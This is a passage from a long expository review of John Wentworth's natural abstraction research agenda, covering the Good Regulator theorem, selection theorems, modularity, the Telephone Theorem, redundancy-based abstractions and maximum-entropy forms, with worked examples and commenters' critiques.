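The proof is short. Call the regulator's full list of responses, one for each game, its strategy. Suppose first that x and x′ give different posteriors. By the fourth condition, the best strategies for them differ in some game. The regulator can only respond differently if its memory differs, so M(x) and M(x′) can't be the same. Now suppose that x and x′ give the same posterior. The same strategy is then best for both, and storing them differently would waste memory. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best strategy. He says the conclusion survives without this, with a more laborious proof.)

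For example, suppose someone draws a coin from the bag of two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and flips it three times in front of the regulator. Later, they offer the regulator a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is the 90% one. The flips are X, the coin's identity is S, and the price of the ticket is Y.

If the price is always 50 cents, the regulator only needs to remember which side came up more often. This takes 1 bit. But suppose the price may be 5, 50 or 95 cents:

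| Heads in three flips | Probability that the coin is heads-heavy | Prices at which to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | none |
| 1 | 10% | 5 cents |
| 2 | 90% | 5 and 50 cents |
| 3 | 99.9% | all three |

Each row calls for a different strategy, so the memory needs four states. The order of the flips doesn't affect any purchase, so the memory doesn't need a separate state for each of the eight sequences. The smallest adequate memory holds 1.84 bits on average, while a full record of the flips would hold 2.27. The regulator could label the four states with colours instead of writing down probabilities such as "90%", and an observer who knew the code could still read off the posterior.

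One commenter applied this to neural networks, with the training data as X, the weights as M, and a new image to classify as Y. The weights have to store whatever the network will need to classify images it hasn't seen. Wentworth expected the theorem to apply to most architectures, though matching the parts of each network to the parts of the theorem would take care. Another commenter doubted that any training set would be varied enough to fully meet the fourth condition, and suggested that a network will store whatever has affected its performance so far. This reading seems more realistic, and it means that what a network models depends on what its training happened to test.

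Wentworth acknowledged that the theorem's bottleneck is somewhat artificial, because the theorem simply requires M to be as small as possible and its mathematics includes no selection process. The theorem also requires the best possible decisions, and real agents fall short of that. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes this requirement. It proves that agents must have world models and belief-like memory if their average regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance, is low.

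### What the models contain

If selection favours agents with world models, anyone who wants to understand those agents has to ask what the models contain. The repaired theorem doesn't determine this, because whoever applies it has to specify S. In the example, S is a choice between two coins. For an agent in a room, S could be the position of every particle or a list of the furniture.

The variety of games also corresponds to the class of queries in Wentworth's first definition of abstraction. The regulator keeps a different summary when the ticket always costs 50 cents than when the price varies. So the theorem, like that definition, leaves open which questions matter.

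In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (October 2021), Wentworth noted that human world models contain things like pencils, cars and other people, and asked how such variables correspond to structures in the world. He expected to find theorems showing that agents evolve to reason with natural abstractions under a fairly broad range of conditions, and that their goals also tend to be about natural abstractions. He had described his repair of the Good Regulator theorem as a side project within a larger effort to learn when a model mirrors the structure of its environment. The argument goes from selection to world models to abstraction, but Wentworth had worked on abstraction for over a year before he repaired the theorem.

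John Wentworth argued on the AXRP podcast that optimality alone doesn't imply natural abstractions. A system could encrypt all its inputs and decrypt them on the way out, with apparent noise in between, and still behave perfectly. He thought the argument also needed the premise that selection finds only broad and robust optima. A broad optimum is one where small changes to the system's parameters, such as its genes or weights, do little damage. Evolution is unlikely to find a design if all similar designs are unfit. A robust optimum is one that still works after small changes in the environment, which matters because selection is based only on samples of the environment.

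Filan observed that neural networks can memorise images made of random pixels with random labels, but take somewhat longer to do so than to learn real images. This suggests that training favours some solutions over others, though it doesn't show that the favoured ones use human concepts.

### Modularity

Modularity was the property Wentworth most wanted to derive from broad and robust optima. Each part of a modular system interacts a lot internally, but only through narrow channels with the other parts. Living things contain many modules. For example, biologists can swap a bacterium's receptor circuits to make it follow a different chemical, or turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating specific genes.

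Modularity is a property of the agent, while Wentworth uses "abstraction" to describe the structure of the world. He kept the two separate so that saying an agent's modules come to reflect the abstractions in its environment would be a substantive claim that could be false.

He had some evidence about causes. In simulations of evolution, modular systems appear when the goals vary in a modular way. No general theorem explained this result. For broad optima he had only rough arguments. The simplest was that if a module has many internal parameters and a narrow interface, many changes to the parameters leave the interface unchanged.

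He tried to support this with calculus. For performance f with two parameters, he measured the breadth of a peak by the determinant f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂², where subscripts mark second derivatives and f₁₂ is the interaction between the parameters. A stronger interaction makes the determinant smaller, so he concluded that peaks are broadest when parameters interact little. This seems backwards, because second derivatives measure how sharply a peak curves, and a smaller determinant therefore means a broader peak. If f₁₁ and f₂₂ are both −1, raising f₁₂ from 0 to 0.8 cuts the determinant from 1 to 0.36 and makes the region of near-optimal settings two-thirds larger, because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other. The simpler argument doesn't depend on this calculation.

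A commenter also questioned the biology, suggesting that evolution may favour modules because they let a small mutation make a large and possibly useful change, such as an extra body segment, rather than because they hide the effects of mutations.

Wentworth nevertheless put selection theorems straight after abstraction in *The Plan* (December 2021), which set out how he hoped to solve alignment, and he expected them to take him most of the way. Modularity was the next major problem on his list. He wanted proofs that broad and robust optima lead to modularity, good generalisation, compression of information and goal-directedness. He argued that a curve fitted to measurements of existing networks would probably fail as soon as engineers built something new, whereas an explanation of why modularity arises could be adapted. He also hoped that a few such theorems, once tested, would let researchers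 determine empirically what a bacterium's world model is.

The modularity theorem didn't arrive on that schedule. In 2022 Wentworth told AXRP that researchers lacked even the right language for modularity. They were measuring it by the pattern of connections in a network, whereas he wanted to measure the information flowing between the network's parts. That year he mentored a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, on how to measure modularity and what selects for it. *Selection Theorems: Modularity*, by Callum McDougall and colleagues (2022), presents the team's reviews of the biology, discusses how to define modularity and proposes ten experiments that the team hoped other people would run. Wentworth's year-end report, *The Plan* (2022), described progress on abstraction but announced no theorem about modularity.

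In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth treated selection theorems as part of a broader question about which internal structures trained and evolved systems converge on. His best guess by then was that singular learning theory, which relates what a model learns to the geometry of its parameter space, provided the right conceptual picture. He hoped for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside a system under selection will come to match natural abstractions outside it.

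Two years later, in *The Plan* (2025), he described this side of the work as still wide open and less well understood than the study of abstractions in the environment. He thought that singular learning theory was probably necessary but that it didn't explain how a network represents its surroundings. A commenter doubted that the theory described learning correctly. In its basic form, it covers a learner that weighs every possible setting of the network, but real training moves in small steps and may never reach a solution whose parts are useless until all are in place.

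Wentworth pointed to *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* as a rough indication of what an answer might look like. It starts with two electronic components in series, trained together so that the second outputs the same 0 or 1 that the first receives. The first could invert every signal as long as the second inverted it back, so the task alone doesn't determine what passes between them. Wentworth said the work was not a solid result and probably not the right approach.

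## Information that survives at a distance, 2020 to 2021

The first definition of abstraction and the repaired Good Regulator theorem both need someone to choose which questions matter. In early 2020 Wentworth found a way to remove most of that choice. Under his second definition, an abstraction of some part of the world keeps whatever helps to predict things far away from it. If X is the detailed state of that part, a summary f(X) keeps enough when

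P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X) for every Y far away from X,

and the abstraction is the smallest summary that does so.

"Far away" means that many other variables lie between X and Y. This distance is often, but not always, in space or time. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a gear, which contains a vast number of jostling atoms but affects the rest of the gearbox only through its angle of rotation. Similarly, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles needs to know which road she will leave San Francisco on, but the turns she takes before that make no difference to her route through Los Angeles.

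This resolves much of the problem with "ana", the two friends' word for DNA whose hash is a prime number, because knowing that some DNA is ana helps predict almost nothing far away. Wentworth argued that information relevant to many different things in many places is probably also relevant to whatever a particular agent cares about.

People's goals can still affect what counts as natural. If enough people chose their friends by whether their DNA was ana, the concept would help to predict who met whom. Wentworth accepted a commenter's general point that influential agents can make a concept natural by using it, and added that something similar happens without agents. If a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, much of its genetic sequence would not help to predict anything far away, but in a world full of related trees, the same sequence helps to predict what is growing in distant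 forests.

Noise keeps most detail from traveling far. Wentworth suggested in 2020 that noise is especially damaging to information stored in the relationship between many variables. Suppose nine people each hold a random bit, and the message is whether the number of 1s is odd. If each person has a 10% chance of misreporting their bit, a listener who hears all nine reports will get the message right only 57% of the time. If instead all nine hold the same bit and the message is that bit, the majority report will be wrong less than once in a thousand times. A network of earthquake sensors has similar redundancy, so it keeps working when one sensor drops out.

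### The ideal gas

The agenda's standard example is a gas in a sealed, insulated box. Wentworth pictures the particles as billiard balls that bounce off one another and the walls without losing energy. A full description of one mole of helium takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers, because each of its 6 × 10²³ atoms has a position and a velocity in three dimensions.

Every collision magnifies errors. If a player shoots a ball along a row of evenly spaced balls and her aim is slightly off, it hits the next ball off-centre and sends that ball away at an angle with a larger error. Each collision multiplies the error by roughly the spacing divided by the diameter of a ball. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, found that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹²,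 or about 240 million, and is as large as the disks. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely would extend the forecast by only one bounce. At ordinary pressures, a gas particle collides billions of times a second. Many authors treat this exponential growth of errors as a mark of chaos, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that errors can grow even faster and gives a gas molecule as an example.

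The total energy behaves differently. Collisions pass energy from one particle to another without changing the total, so an observer who knows the total to within 1% today will still know it to within 1% tomorrow. The number of particles and the volume of the box also stay the same. (The total momentum doesn't, because the walls push back on the particles.)

After a short time, the gas's energy, number of atoms and volume are enough to predict everything about it that anyone can still predict. Suppose the mole of helium has 3,740 joules of kinetic energy and the box holds 25 litres. The temperature is then 2E/(3Nk), or about 300 kelvin, and the pressure is 2E/(3V), or about 100,000 pascals, close to atmospheric pressure, where E is the energy, N the number of atoms, V the volume and k Boltzmann's constant. The best forecast for a single atom is that it is equally likely to be anywhere in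 the box, with a speed drawn from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution for that temperature. Someone who measured every atom an hour ago, as precisely as any instrument allows, couldn't make a better forecast.

The laws of motion in this model are deterministic and reversible, so they can't destroy information. But a position has infinitely many digits, and an observer knows only the first few. As the particles collide, later and later digits begin to affect where everything goes. The observer's original knowledge survives only as knowledge about how the early and late digits are related. Similarly, someone who hears that two hidden coins landed the same way up has learned one bit about the pair and nothing about either coin on its own.

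*Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, a later restatement of the argument, compares chaos to a randomly chosen function that takes a million bits and outputs one. For someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits, 2⁵⁰ inputs are still possible, and almost exactly half of them output 1. On average, that person has less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions are this sensitive, so quantities like energy, which an observer can predict from imprecise measurements, are rare exceptions. According to the essay, there is still no general way to take any function and find its insensitive quantities.

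The gas example matters to the agenda because it assumes almost nothing about the observer. A human, an alien and a superintelligence all have instruments of limited precision, so they will all track the same three numbers. The 2025 version of *The Plan* calls this approach "territory-first", since it explains an abstraction by the properties of the physical system rather than those of any particular mind. In comments on an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth compared information at a distance to the conservation of energy, which someone has to notice and write down but which is the same whoever does so.

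It is less clear how far the example generalises. A commenter on Wentworth's account of chaos raised the case of a document about an ancient event that left little other evidence. The document's accuracy may no longer predictably affect anything, yet people easily understand the concept of accuracy. Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems doesn't explain all human concepts, but maintained that information at a distance does. He said that for a concept like "accurate", the relevant variables include people's models of the world and how those models correspond to it. That may be right, but nobody had written down a model with those variables, whereas the physics of gases was already complete.

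### The hypothesis of April 2021

Wentworth's April 2021 statement of the natural abstraction hypothesis extends this picture from gases to the world in general. He divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
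- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures, meaning brains, neural networks and other designs for a mind, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others were true. For example, neural networks might all converge on summaries that no human recognises. Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and he hoped eventually to test them with an "abstraction thermometer" that would find the abstractions in any environment. He expected to establish convergence mainly by proving theorems about which minds learn which abstractions, although he wasn't sure what to prove.

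He cited the success of science as evidence for abstractability. Billions of variables could in principle affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but experimenters who control about a dozen of them get a consistent speed. A commenter replied that the social sciences are a notable exception and may be a better guide to human values than sleds are. This evidence is also subject to a selection effect, since the most successful sciences tend to study systems that a few variables can predict.

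The same commenter thought that a strong form of the hypothesis was "pretty much false", because languages, cultures and even academic fields develop different abstractions. This happens even though human brains are nearly alike, and an AI's design could differ from a human brain far more than human brains differ from each other. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and present-day humans may likewise lack concepts that will seem obvious to an advanced AI. The commenter distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that low-dimensional summaries work well, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that only one set of them is natural. The success of science supports only the useful version, but alignment becomes much easier if the unique version is true.

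Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators. A navigator sailing between two islands imagines a third and tracks its position relative to the stars during the journey. Navigators trained this way have great difficulty understanding a chart drawn from above. Western anthropologists had as much trouble understanding the navigators, and some concluded that the third island was an emergency refuge, even though that island sometimes doesn't exist.

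Wentworth replied that minds may use different abstractions as long as they choose them from the same set, and that this set is approximately discrete. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, and someone with no interest in trees may have no concept of a tree. But he expected no other natural abstraction to be arbitrarily close to "tree". A mind's data and values would then determine only which of the available abstractions it uses. He thought this would be enough for alignment, because someone could specify a human concept to an AI only roughly and still pick out the right one.

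A commenter questioned whether the set really is discrete, comparing concepts to a palette of 100 colours for compressing a photograph. The best palette changes slightly if the photograph changes slightly, or if the programmer measures errors differently, so concepts might also vary continuously from mind to mind. Wentworth answered with a scatter plot of six clusters in two rows of three. Different algorithms will draw slightly different boundaries. They may find the six clusters, the two rows, the three columns or one big group, but they won't find a continuous series of groupings in between.

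This answer seems good where the data have gaps. Trees differ from other things in many ways at once, so few objects fall in between. But the colours in a rainbow have no gaps between them, and nothing in Wentworth's argument determines where orange ends. Another commenter found the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because what people mean by justice probably depends on human social instincts, which depend on the accidents of evolution. Wentworth distinguished the things people care about from human values themselves. He later put at least 85% probability on the hypothesis being true and the things people care about being natural abstractions, but he was less sure that human values are.

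### The Telephone Theorem

The hypothesis would be easier to test if researchers knew what kind of information survives at a distance. In August 2021 Wentworth posted an answer, *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which players pass a whispered message down a line. The words are usually unrecognisable by the end, but the message may still be roughly the right length.

The original message is M₀, and the later ones are M₁, M₂ and so on. Each player hears only the previous message, so once someone knows Mₙ, the earlier messages don't help to predict Mₙ₊₁. Such a sequence is called a Markov chain. To apply the idea to a physical system, Wentworth divides its causal graph into layers that information has to cross. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables such that, once their values are known, everything inside the blanket is independent of everything outside it. The air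 around a hot toaster forms a series of such layers between the toaster and a distant thermometer. For the gas in the box, the layers are snapshots of all the particles at successive moments.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a note by one of the agenda's later reviewers, precisely states the second of the theorem's two parts for variables with finitely many possible values.

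First, I(M₀; Mₙ) never rises as n increases, and it converges to a limit.

Second, I(M₀; Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)), and

P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀ | fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)).

A step preserves all the information about the original message only if some quantity has the same value when calculated from either of the two neighbouring messages, and contains all the information in either message about the original. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. Conserved quantities such as energy are the obvious examples in physics.

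The proof takes five steps:

1. By the data processing inequality, Mₙ₊₁ can't contain more information about M₀ than Mₙ does. Mutual information also can't be negative. A sequence that never rises and never goes below zero must converge, which proves the first part.
2. The information lost in one step is I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁). This follows from the same identity that proves the data processing inequality. If the step loses nothing, the right-hand side is zero, so Mₙ has nothing to add about M₀ for someone who already knows Mₙ₊₁.
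3. Let a and b be values of Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ that can occur together. Someone who knows both should give M₀ the distribution P(M₀ | a), because M₀ affects b only through a. By step 2, she should also give it the distribution P(M₀ | b). The two distributions must therefore be equal.
4. Let fₙ(a) be the whole distribution P(M₀ | a), and let fₙ₊₁(b) be P(M₀ | b). By step 3, these agree with probability 1. Keeping only fₙ(a) loses nothing relevant, because any two values of Mₙ with the same fₙ lead to the same beliefs about M₀. The same is true of fₙ₊₁.
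5. For the converse, suppose that functions with these properties exist. Then P(M₀ | a) = P(M₀ | b) whenever a and b can occur together, so Mₙ has nothing to add for someone who knows Mₙ₊₁. By step 2, the step loses no information.

The function in step 4 is the posterior distribution, which is also what the regulator must store in Wentworth's corrected version of the Good Regulator theorem.

Suppose, for example, that a message has two bits, each set by a fair coin flip. At every step, the players copy the first bit perfectly but flip the second with probability 0.1.

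| Steps | Bits of information from the perfect copy | Bits of information from the noisy copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.008 | 1.008 |

The total converges to 1 bit, and the function that carries this bit reads the first half of the message. Someone who receives the tenth message knows the first original bit for certain but has only a 55% chance of guessing the second correctly.

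The surviving information can change form. If the players inverted the first bit at every step, a listener could still recover it by counting the steps. If a colony of cells doubles every hour, someone who knows its size to within 1% after ten hours can divide by 1,024 to get its original size to within 1%. The surviving information can also lie in a relationship between bits. Suppose that at each step the players toss a fair coin and flip both bits if it lands heads. Neither bit alone then carries any information about the original message, but whether the two bits match never changes. Noise usually destroys such relationships, and this one survives only because the noise always flips both bits or neither.

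### What happens before the limit

In the noisy-bit example, every step loses some information. The tenth message has 0.008 bits about the noisy bit and the eleventh has 0.005. The second part of the theorem therefore applies only to the limit of the chain, not to any actual step. A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* pointed out that Wentworth's proof assumed that the information stabilises exactly, and that he had neither stated nor proved a version for gradual convergence. The outside reviewers later wrote out a formal proof. The idea carries over to gradual convergence essentially because the information lost in a step equals the average KL divergence between the posteriors before and after it, so the two posteriors become nearly the same as the losses shrink to zero.

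Wentworth did discuss one kind of gradual convergence. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with an independent error in each cut that has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and then throws the original away. She copies each of those pieces twice, throws them away too, and keeps going. No string is exactly as long as the one it copies, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, because the errors largely cancel once there are many strings. After ten generations there are 1,024 strings, and their average is still within about 1 centimetre of the original length. The error will never grow much beyond that, however long she continues. If she made only one copy each time, the typical error would reach 10 centimetres after 100 generations. Wentworth suspected, but didn't know, that quantities conserved only in the limit always involve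 averages of this kind.

The theorem doesn't determine how quickly information reaches its limit. If the players flipped the second bit with a probability of only 0.001 at each step, it would still carry 0.56 bits of information after 100 steps and about 0.01 after 1,000, although the limit would be zero. Most everyday predictions are about intermediate distances. By evening, no one could tell from the kitchen how hot the morning's coffee was, but "hot coffee" is a useful concept for about half an hour. A commenter suggested measuring how far each piece of information travels instead of asking whether it survives forever. For example, someone walking away from a picture gradually loses detail.

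The commenter who raised the problem of gradual convergence also found the mathematics close to tautological. On this reading, the theorem establishes that the posterior is enough for predicting M₀, which is true by definition, and that the loss of information can't continue forever. Researchers would like a list of actual quantities, such as the temperature of a gas or the length of a message, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them. This seems a fair description of the proof, but the result does change where to look, because a programmer can search for constraints between neighbouring layers without first calculating how every pair of distant variables is related. Wentworth expected this to be much easier in large systems.

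The commenter also noticed that the theorem describes how information about a single starting point moves outwards. An abstraction of a tree has to help predict many distant things, which may depend on different facts about the tree. The theorem doesn't show that a single small summary can help predict them all.

It doesn't guarantee that the information reaching even one distant place will be small. If someone copies a terabyte of files perfectly from one hard drive to the next, the whole terabyte survives. Wentworth had made the same point about chaos, noting that if a system has a mole of variables, a summary that leaves out only ten million of them isn't much help. He regarded the size of the summaries as a question for experiments.

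The theorem also does not show that minds use the information that survives. Wentworth's belief that most human abstractions summarise information at a distance was a separate claim. One commenter noted that every pixel he sees counts as information that has reached him from a distance, but his model of the world contains far less information than those pixels. The surviving information may therefore set only a loose upper limit on what a mind has reason to represent.

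A result from earlier in 2021 suggested that the summaries would at least have a simple form. The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem covers independent samples from the same distribution. Under its conditions, a sufficient statistic can stay the same size as more samples arrive only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family, and the statistic is then a sum of features of each sample. For the normal distribution, the sum of the samples and the sum of their squares are enough. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends this to samples that are neither independent nor identically distributed, provided that their causal graph is sparse, so that each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarise all the information the variables contain about some unknown, and each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, then fewer than k²D variables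 can be exceptions to the exponential form. For a circuit of NAND gates, k is 6, so a three-number summary of a million gates allows fewer than 108 exceptions. Wentworth concluded that most abstractions should mostly take this form, which would let a program represent each one as a short list of features and weights instead of a whole probability distribution. But the result assumes that a small summary exists, and when he posted the Telephone Theorem he still had no satisfying explanation of when or why conserved quantities fit the exponential form.

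## Abstraction as redundant information, 2022 to 2023

The Telephone Theorem requires a causal graph and a chosen sequence of layers, which makes it awkward to use on most real systems. For a hot toaster, a sequence that ends at the kitchen window may give a different summary from one that ends at the ceiling, and the theorem provides no way to combine the two. Some concepts don't fit this framework. One commenter's examples were "it is nighttime" and "illegal", which help people predict things but have no particular location.

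In early 2022, Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defined an abstraction as information recoverable from many different parts of a system. This definition doesn't mention distance. He arrived at it through the Telephone Theorem, reasoning that information that gets through an endless chain must be present in every layer.

The new definition suits pencils, which are scattered around the world. Anyone who takes a few apart can learn that pencils have graphite cores and predict what is inside the others. The definition also suits a spinning gear, since a small patch of metal is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear is turning. Wentworth imagined patches of about a hundred atoms, which seems too few. At room temperature an iron atom jiggles at about 200 metres per second in any given direction, so the average velocity of a hundred atoms would be off by about 20 metres per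 second. With a hundred million atoms, the error would be only about 2 centimetres per second, and the patch would still be about a tenth of a micrometre across.

### Redrawing one variable at a time

To make the idea exact, Wentworth asked what someone could still work out about a part after throwing that part away. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take N variables with a known joint distribution P, and draw a value for each. Call this starting state X⁰.
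2. Pick one variable at random and erase its value.
3. Draw a new value for it from P(Xᵢ | all the other variables), using the current values of the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 endlessly, and call the result X^∞.

The redundant information is whatever X^∞ reveals about X⁰, which amounts to I(X⁰; X^∞) bits. The abstraction is a summary F that keeps all of it:

P(X^∞ | F(X⁰)) = P(X^∞ | X⁰).

Suppose the variables are the genomes of many people. At most positions everyone has the same letter, so a redrawn genome will have that letter too. Where 10% of people carry a mutation, a redrawn genome will carry it with about 10% probability. The process therefore preserves the common sequence but loses the information about who had which mutation.

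Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They normally want the samples to stop depending on the starting state as soon as possible, but Wentworth wanted to know what information about the starting state remains however long the procedure runs.

A small example shows both outcomes. Let each of three variables contain two bits. The first is a perfect copy of one shared coin flip, and the second is a private coin flip of its own. One run might begin like this:

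| Step | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Redraw X₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Redraw X₁ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Redraw X₃ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whichever variable someone erases, the other two still contain the shared bit, which is 1, so the new value always begins with a 1. They contain no information about the erased private bit, so a new coin flip replaces it. After 20 steps, the chance that a particular private bit has never been redrawn is about 0.03%. Of the 4 bits of entropy in the starting state, the endless process preserves only the shared bit.

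This notion of redundancy is fairly loose, because the other variables only have to contain the information jointly. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips and X₃ records whether they match. Any single variable provides no information about either of the others, but any two determine the third. Redrawing one variable given the other two therefore never changes it, so all the information in the system counts as redundant.

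### Noisy copies

Now suppose the copies are slightly unreliable. A hidden coin flip produces three visible copies, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If two copies are 1s, a redrawn third copy will be a 1 about 99% of the time. Eventually a redraw produces a 0. If one of the other two copies is redrawn next, the remaining pair disagree, so the new value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If all three copies start as 1s, the chance that most of them are still 1s is 97% after 10 steps, 76% after 100, and barely above 50% after 1,000, and in the limit the copies retain no information about their starting values.

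The same thing happens in any finite system where every combination of values is possible. Only perfect constraints survive forever, as in the Telephone Theorem, but the loss can be extremely slow. With nine copies instead of three, it takes more than two million steps for the chance that the majority is unchanged to fall to 76%. Wentworth noted that the time this loss takes often grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a large system keeps a lot of information for as long as anyone could run the process.

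Wentworth therefore let the number of variables go to infinity as well, but the result then depends on which limit is taken first. In his example, N people measure a stick, each with a typical error of σ. Each round redraws the stick's length from the measurements and then redraws all the measurements from the new length. After T rounds, the length has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). With 10,000 measurements and an error of 1 centimetre, the drift is about a millimetre after 50 rounds and a centimetre after 5,000. If N goes to infinity first, the length is preserved through any number of rounds, but if T goes first, all information about the original length is lost. Wentworth was aiming for what he called physics-level rigour, and he wrote that he would deal with such subtleties "mainly by ignoring them and hoping a mathematician comes along".

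A commenter pointed out that in an infinite system, the starting and final states may share infinitely many bits, in which case no small summary can hold them all. The definition assumes that F exists but doesn't show that it is small. Wentworth and Lorell later dealt with approximation by replacing the definition with natural latents, although resampling remained useful. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses it to construct latents, and *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* is an attempt to bound the errors it introduces.

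The same commenter asked what it means to redraw part of the physical world. The new value comes from somebody's probabilities, not from physically replacing a patch of a gear, so the abstractions may depend on whose probabilities they are. The pencil example has a related difficulty. Its variables are already pencils, so someone must have distinguished the pencils from everything else before the redrawing began.

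In reply to another comment, Wentworth said that he was working from a "God's eye" model of the whole system, and that he expected an agent inside it to be able to measure only the system's natural abstractions. He planned to ask later which models an agent could build from those. An agent inside the system is too small to model all of it, which explains why every observer is uncertain but not why they should all have the same probabilities.

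Another commenter asked whether "blob of random noise" would count as an abstraction, since all such blobs are unpredictable. Wentworth answered that if the blobs have the same average and spread, those two numbers are the abstraction, but if they have nothing in common statistically, the category doesn't count as an abstraction under the definition. He expected that mathematical concepts such as groups would eventually require something beyond mutual information.

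### The link to distance

Wentworth claimed that redundancy gives the same abstractions as information at a distance, but with one summary that works in every direction. He offered two theorems in support.

According to the first, redrawing keeps interactions local. If each variable originally interacts directly only with its neighbours in a graph, the same is true in X^∞ once X⁰ is known. In a gear, the vibrations that remain after accounting for the rotation still pass only between adjacent patches.

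The second concerns any endless sequence of nested layers B₁, B₂ and so on that don't overlap:

I(B₁; Bₙ | F(X)) → 0 as n → ∞.

Once the redundant information is known, distant parts of the system carry no further information about each other. The proof sketch applies the Telephone Theorem to X^∞. If any information gets through all the layers, some quantity must be exactly computable from either of two neighbouring layers. Redrawing a variable in one layer can't change this quantity, because the other layer still fixes its value. The quantity is therefore part of F, and no other information can reach distant layers.

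This argument depends on the first theorem, whose proof has a gap. The proof uses the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which normally requires every combination of values to be possible, but the perfect constraints that let information survive make some combinations impossible. Wentworth later concluded that his proof was incorrect. The argument about neighbouring layers still shows that F contains all the information in the Telephone Theorem's conserved quantities, but no longer shows that distant parts are independent given F.

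At the time, Wentworth considered abstractability "basically proven" for worlds with local laws if the proofs held up. He acknowledged that he hadn't addressed how many dimensions the summaries would have, which is a large omission because abstractability is mainly the claim that they have few. He also estimated that a program could now calculate abstractions in a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of variables. He wasn't yet ready to run tests, because he expected interesting results only from large models, and a model with a million variables would require 10¹⁸ operations.

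### The maximum-entropy form

A faster method would need more information about what the details look like once the abstraction is fixed. In *Maxent and Abstractions* (May 2022), Wentworth proposed that these details usually follow a maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most uncertain distribution compatible with given averages. For example, if a die is known only to average 4.5 per roll, the maximum-entropy distribution makes each number about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower number, from 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

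Write X_L for the low-level variables and X_H for the abstraction. The proposed form is

P(X_L | X_H) = (1/Z) P(X_L) exp[λ(X_H) · Σᵢ fᵢ(Xᵢ, parents of Xᵢ)].

Each fᵢ is a list of features that depend only on one variable and its parents (the variables with arrows into it). The abstraction affects the details only through the weights λ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a gas, the feature is each particle's energy and the weight depends on the temperature. At 300 kelvin, an extra 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules makes a state about 2.7 times less likely.

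Wentworth wanted this form because it would make abstractions much easier to calculate and to use in calculations. A full probability table for 1,000 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰¹ entries for each value of the abstraction. If each variable has two parents and the abstraction consists of three numbers, 24,000 numbers are enough to specify all the features. A program could then adjust three weights to predict the effect of changing the abstraction.

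The first of his two partial arguments for the form starts from the Telephone Theorem. Someone who hears a later message has beliefs about the original that are a weighted average of what they would believe after hearing each possible earlier message. Averaging distributions tends to increase uncertainty, so uncertainty should grow until only the conserved quantities limit it. Averaging is linear, so those quantities should be expected values.

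This partly answers a question Wentworth raised on AXRP the same month. It makes sense that people use distributions that are as uncertain as possible, but he found it strange that the constraints are so often on averages. He called the argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result by computer on small systems. The argument also treats information as moving along a single line, so it can't show that the features are sums over local parts.

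The second argument does give local sums, by applying the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem to the resampled variables. But the theorem allows some exceptions, and the argument also relies on the claim that resampling keeps interactions local. Wentworth saw that if small errors are allowed, the information that survives resampling might differ from the information that travels far. He had no efficient way to compare the two in a large system.

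### Theory ahead of practice

In his December 2022 progress report, Wentworth wrote that he had finally found a satisfying proof of the maximum-entropy form for causal graphs, and that every week or two he had an interesting new idea for using it. He hadn't written up the proof, but he planned to turn it into a paper, which he hoped would draw complex systems researchers to the problem.

He also reported that theory had advanced considerably faster than he expected, but that crossing the theory-practice gap (getting a correct theory to work on real systems) had gone slightly slower. A year earlier he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but this "basically didn't happen". He had run a few experiments but hadn't written those up either. Conferences, workshops and training new researchers had taken much of his time.

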